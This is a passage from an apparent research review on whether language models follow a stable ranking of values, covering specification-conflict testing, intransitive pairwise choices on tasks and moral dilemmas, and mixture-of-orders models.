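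Twelve leading models answered about 300,000 scenarios, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 of the scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, using three models as judges. In a random sample of scenarios, all five broke the specification or left its application unclear 1.1 percent of the time. Among scenarios where their answers differed strongly, this happened 5.1 percent of the time. If five quite different answers all fail, the principles most likely contradict each other, so no answer would pass. The judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently.

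This is a good way to find conflicts that a specification doesn't settle, but it can't recover a ranking of the values. The 3,307 values form almost 5.5 million pairs, and the sample contains less than 3 percent of them. For any given ranking, it would include only about 90 of the 3,306 adjacent pairs. The study also reports that Claude models emphasise ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth. Those patterns come from counting the values that each model's answers express more than other models' do, which doesn't show which other values either would rank below them.

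### One order or several

Most of these studies assume one ranking and treat contradictory choices as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026). They gave seven models all 1,225 pairs from each set of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or whom a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

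If a model with a single order and independent noise picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent, it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The data violated this condition by more than such noise could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations remained significant when the researchers compared only choices with the same wording and order. For example, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

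The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orders, allowing for some random choices. To test it, they held back every comparison of some pairs and predicted the results from the rest. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single order and often better, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. This is strong evidence that the extra orders capture more than noise, because fitting noise would not improve predictions for the held-back pairs.

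In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one order. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, where it consistently protected children and pregnant women. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the same dilemmas took nearly five orders.

Finding several orders in a model's choices doesn't necessarily mean that it has several sets of values. It also took about three orders to describe how DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, even though these comparisons have right answers. Two of the orders put Denver third, while the most common one put it forty-first. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of orders from noise that affects several items together.

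### The cases for and against a stable order

The designs differ in how much they can show about a priority order:

| Study | Pairs tested | Other values held level? | One order tested against alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues | All 10, in 108 scenarios each | Yes, apart from the operator's position | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 broad pairs, 5,728 dilemmas in total | No | No |
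| Chiu and colleagues | Up to 120, 3,000 dilemmas in total | No | No, but compared contexts |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Up to 120, same dilemmas | No | Only by allowing neutral answers |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues | 12 of 45, 120 questions each | No | No, but compared settings and roles |
| Yamani and colleagues | 5 of 15, 50 runs per question | Only in the abstract questions | No, but compared tasks |
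| Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | Under 3% of 5.5 million | No | No |
| Chawla and colleagues | All 1,225 per task, eight versions each | No, items differ in many ways | Yes |

The best evidence for a stable order is that some rankings barely change. Chiu and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ranking of values across five kinds of context, such as healthcare and education, and found an agreement of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models within a family usually agree about which values come first and last. A single order can describe Gemma 4 31B's choices among 50 kinds of people. gpt-oss-120b favoured the operator whether the operator's message came first or last.

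However, the instruction experiments reversed which instruction took priority without changing the wording of either. Chawla and colleagues still found violations after controlling for wording and position, so better questionnaires would not remove all of them. Many models also decline to choose between values when given the option.

The second case seems stronger, because a ranking based on many choices can be stable even when the choices are not. Suppose a model follows one order 60 percent of the time and the reverse order 40 percent of the time. Every sample of a thousand choices per pair will almost certainly produce the same ranking, but 40 percent of the choices will go against it. Agreement between rankings from different contexts therefore shows that the proportions are stable, which is enough to predict averages but not what the model will do in a particular conflict.

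A model whose individual choices were equally stable might still not have a strict priority order. None of the value studies tested each value against all the lower-ranked ones at once, so even their most stable rankings could come from weighted values that trade off against each other.
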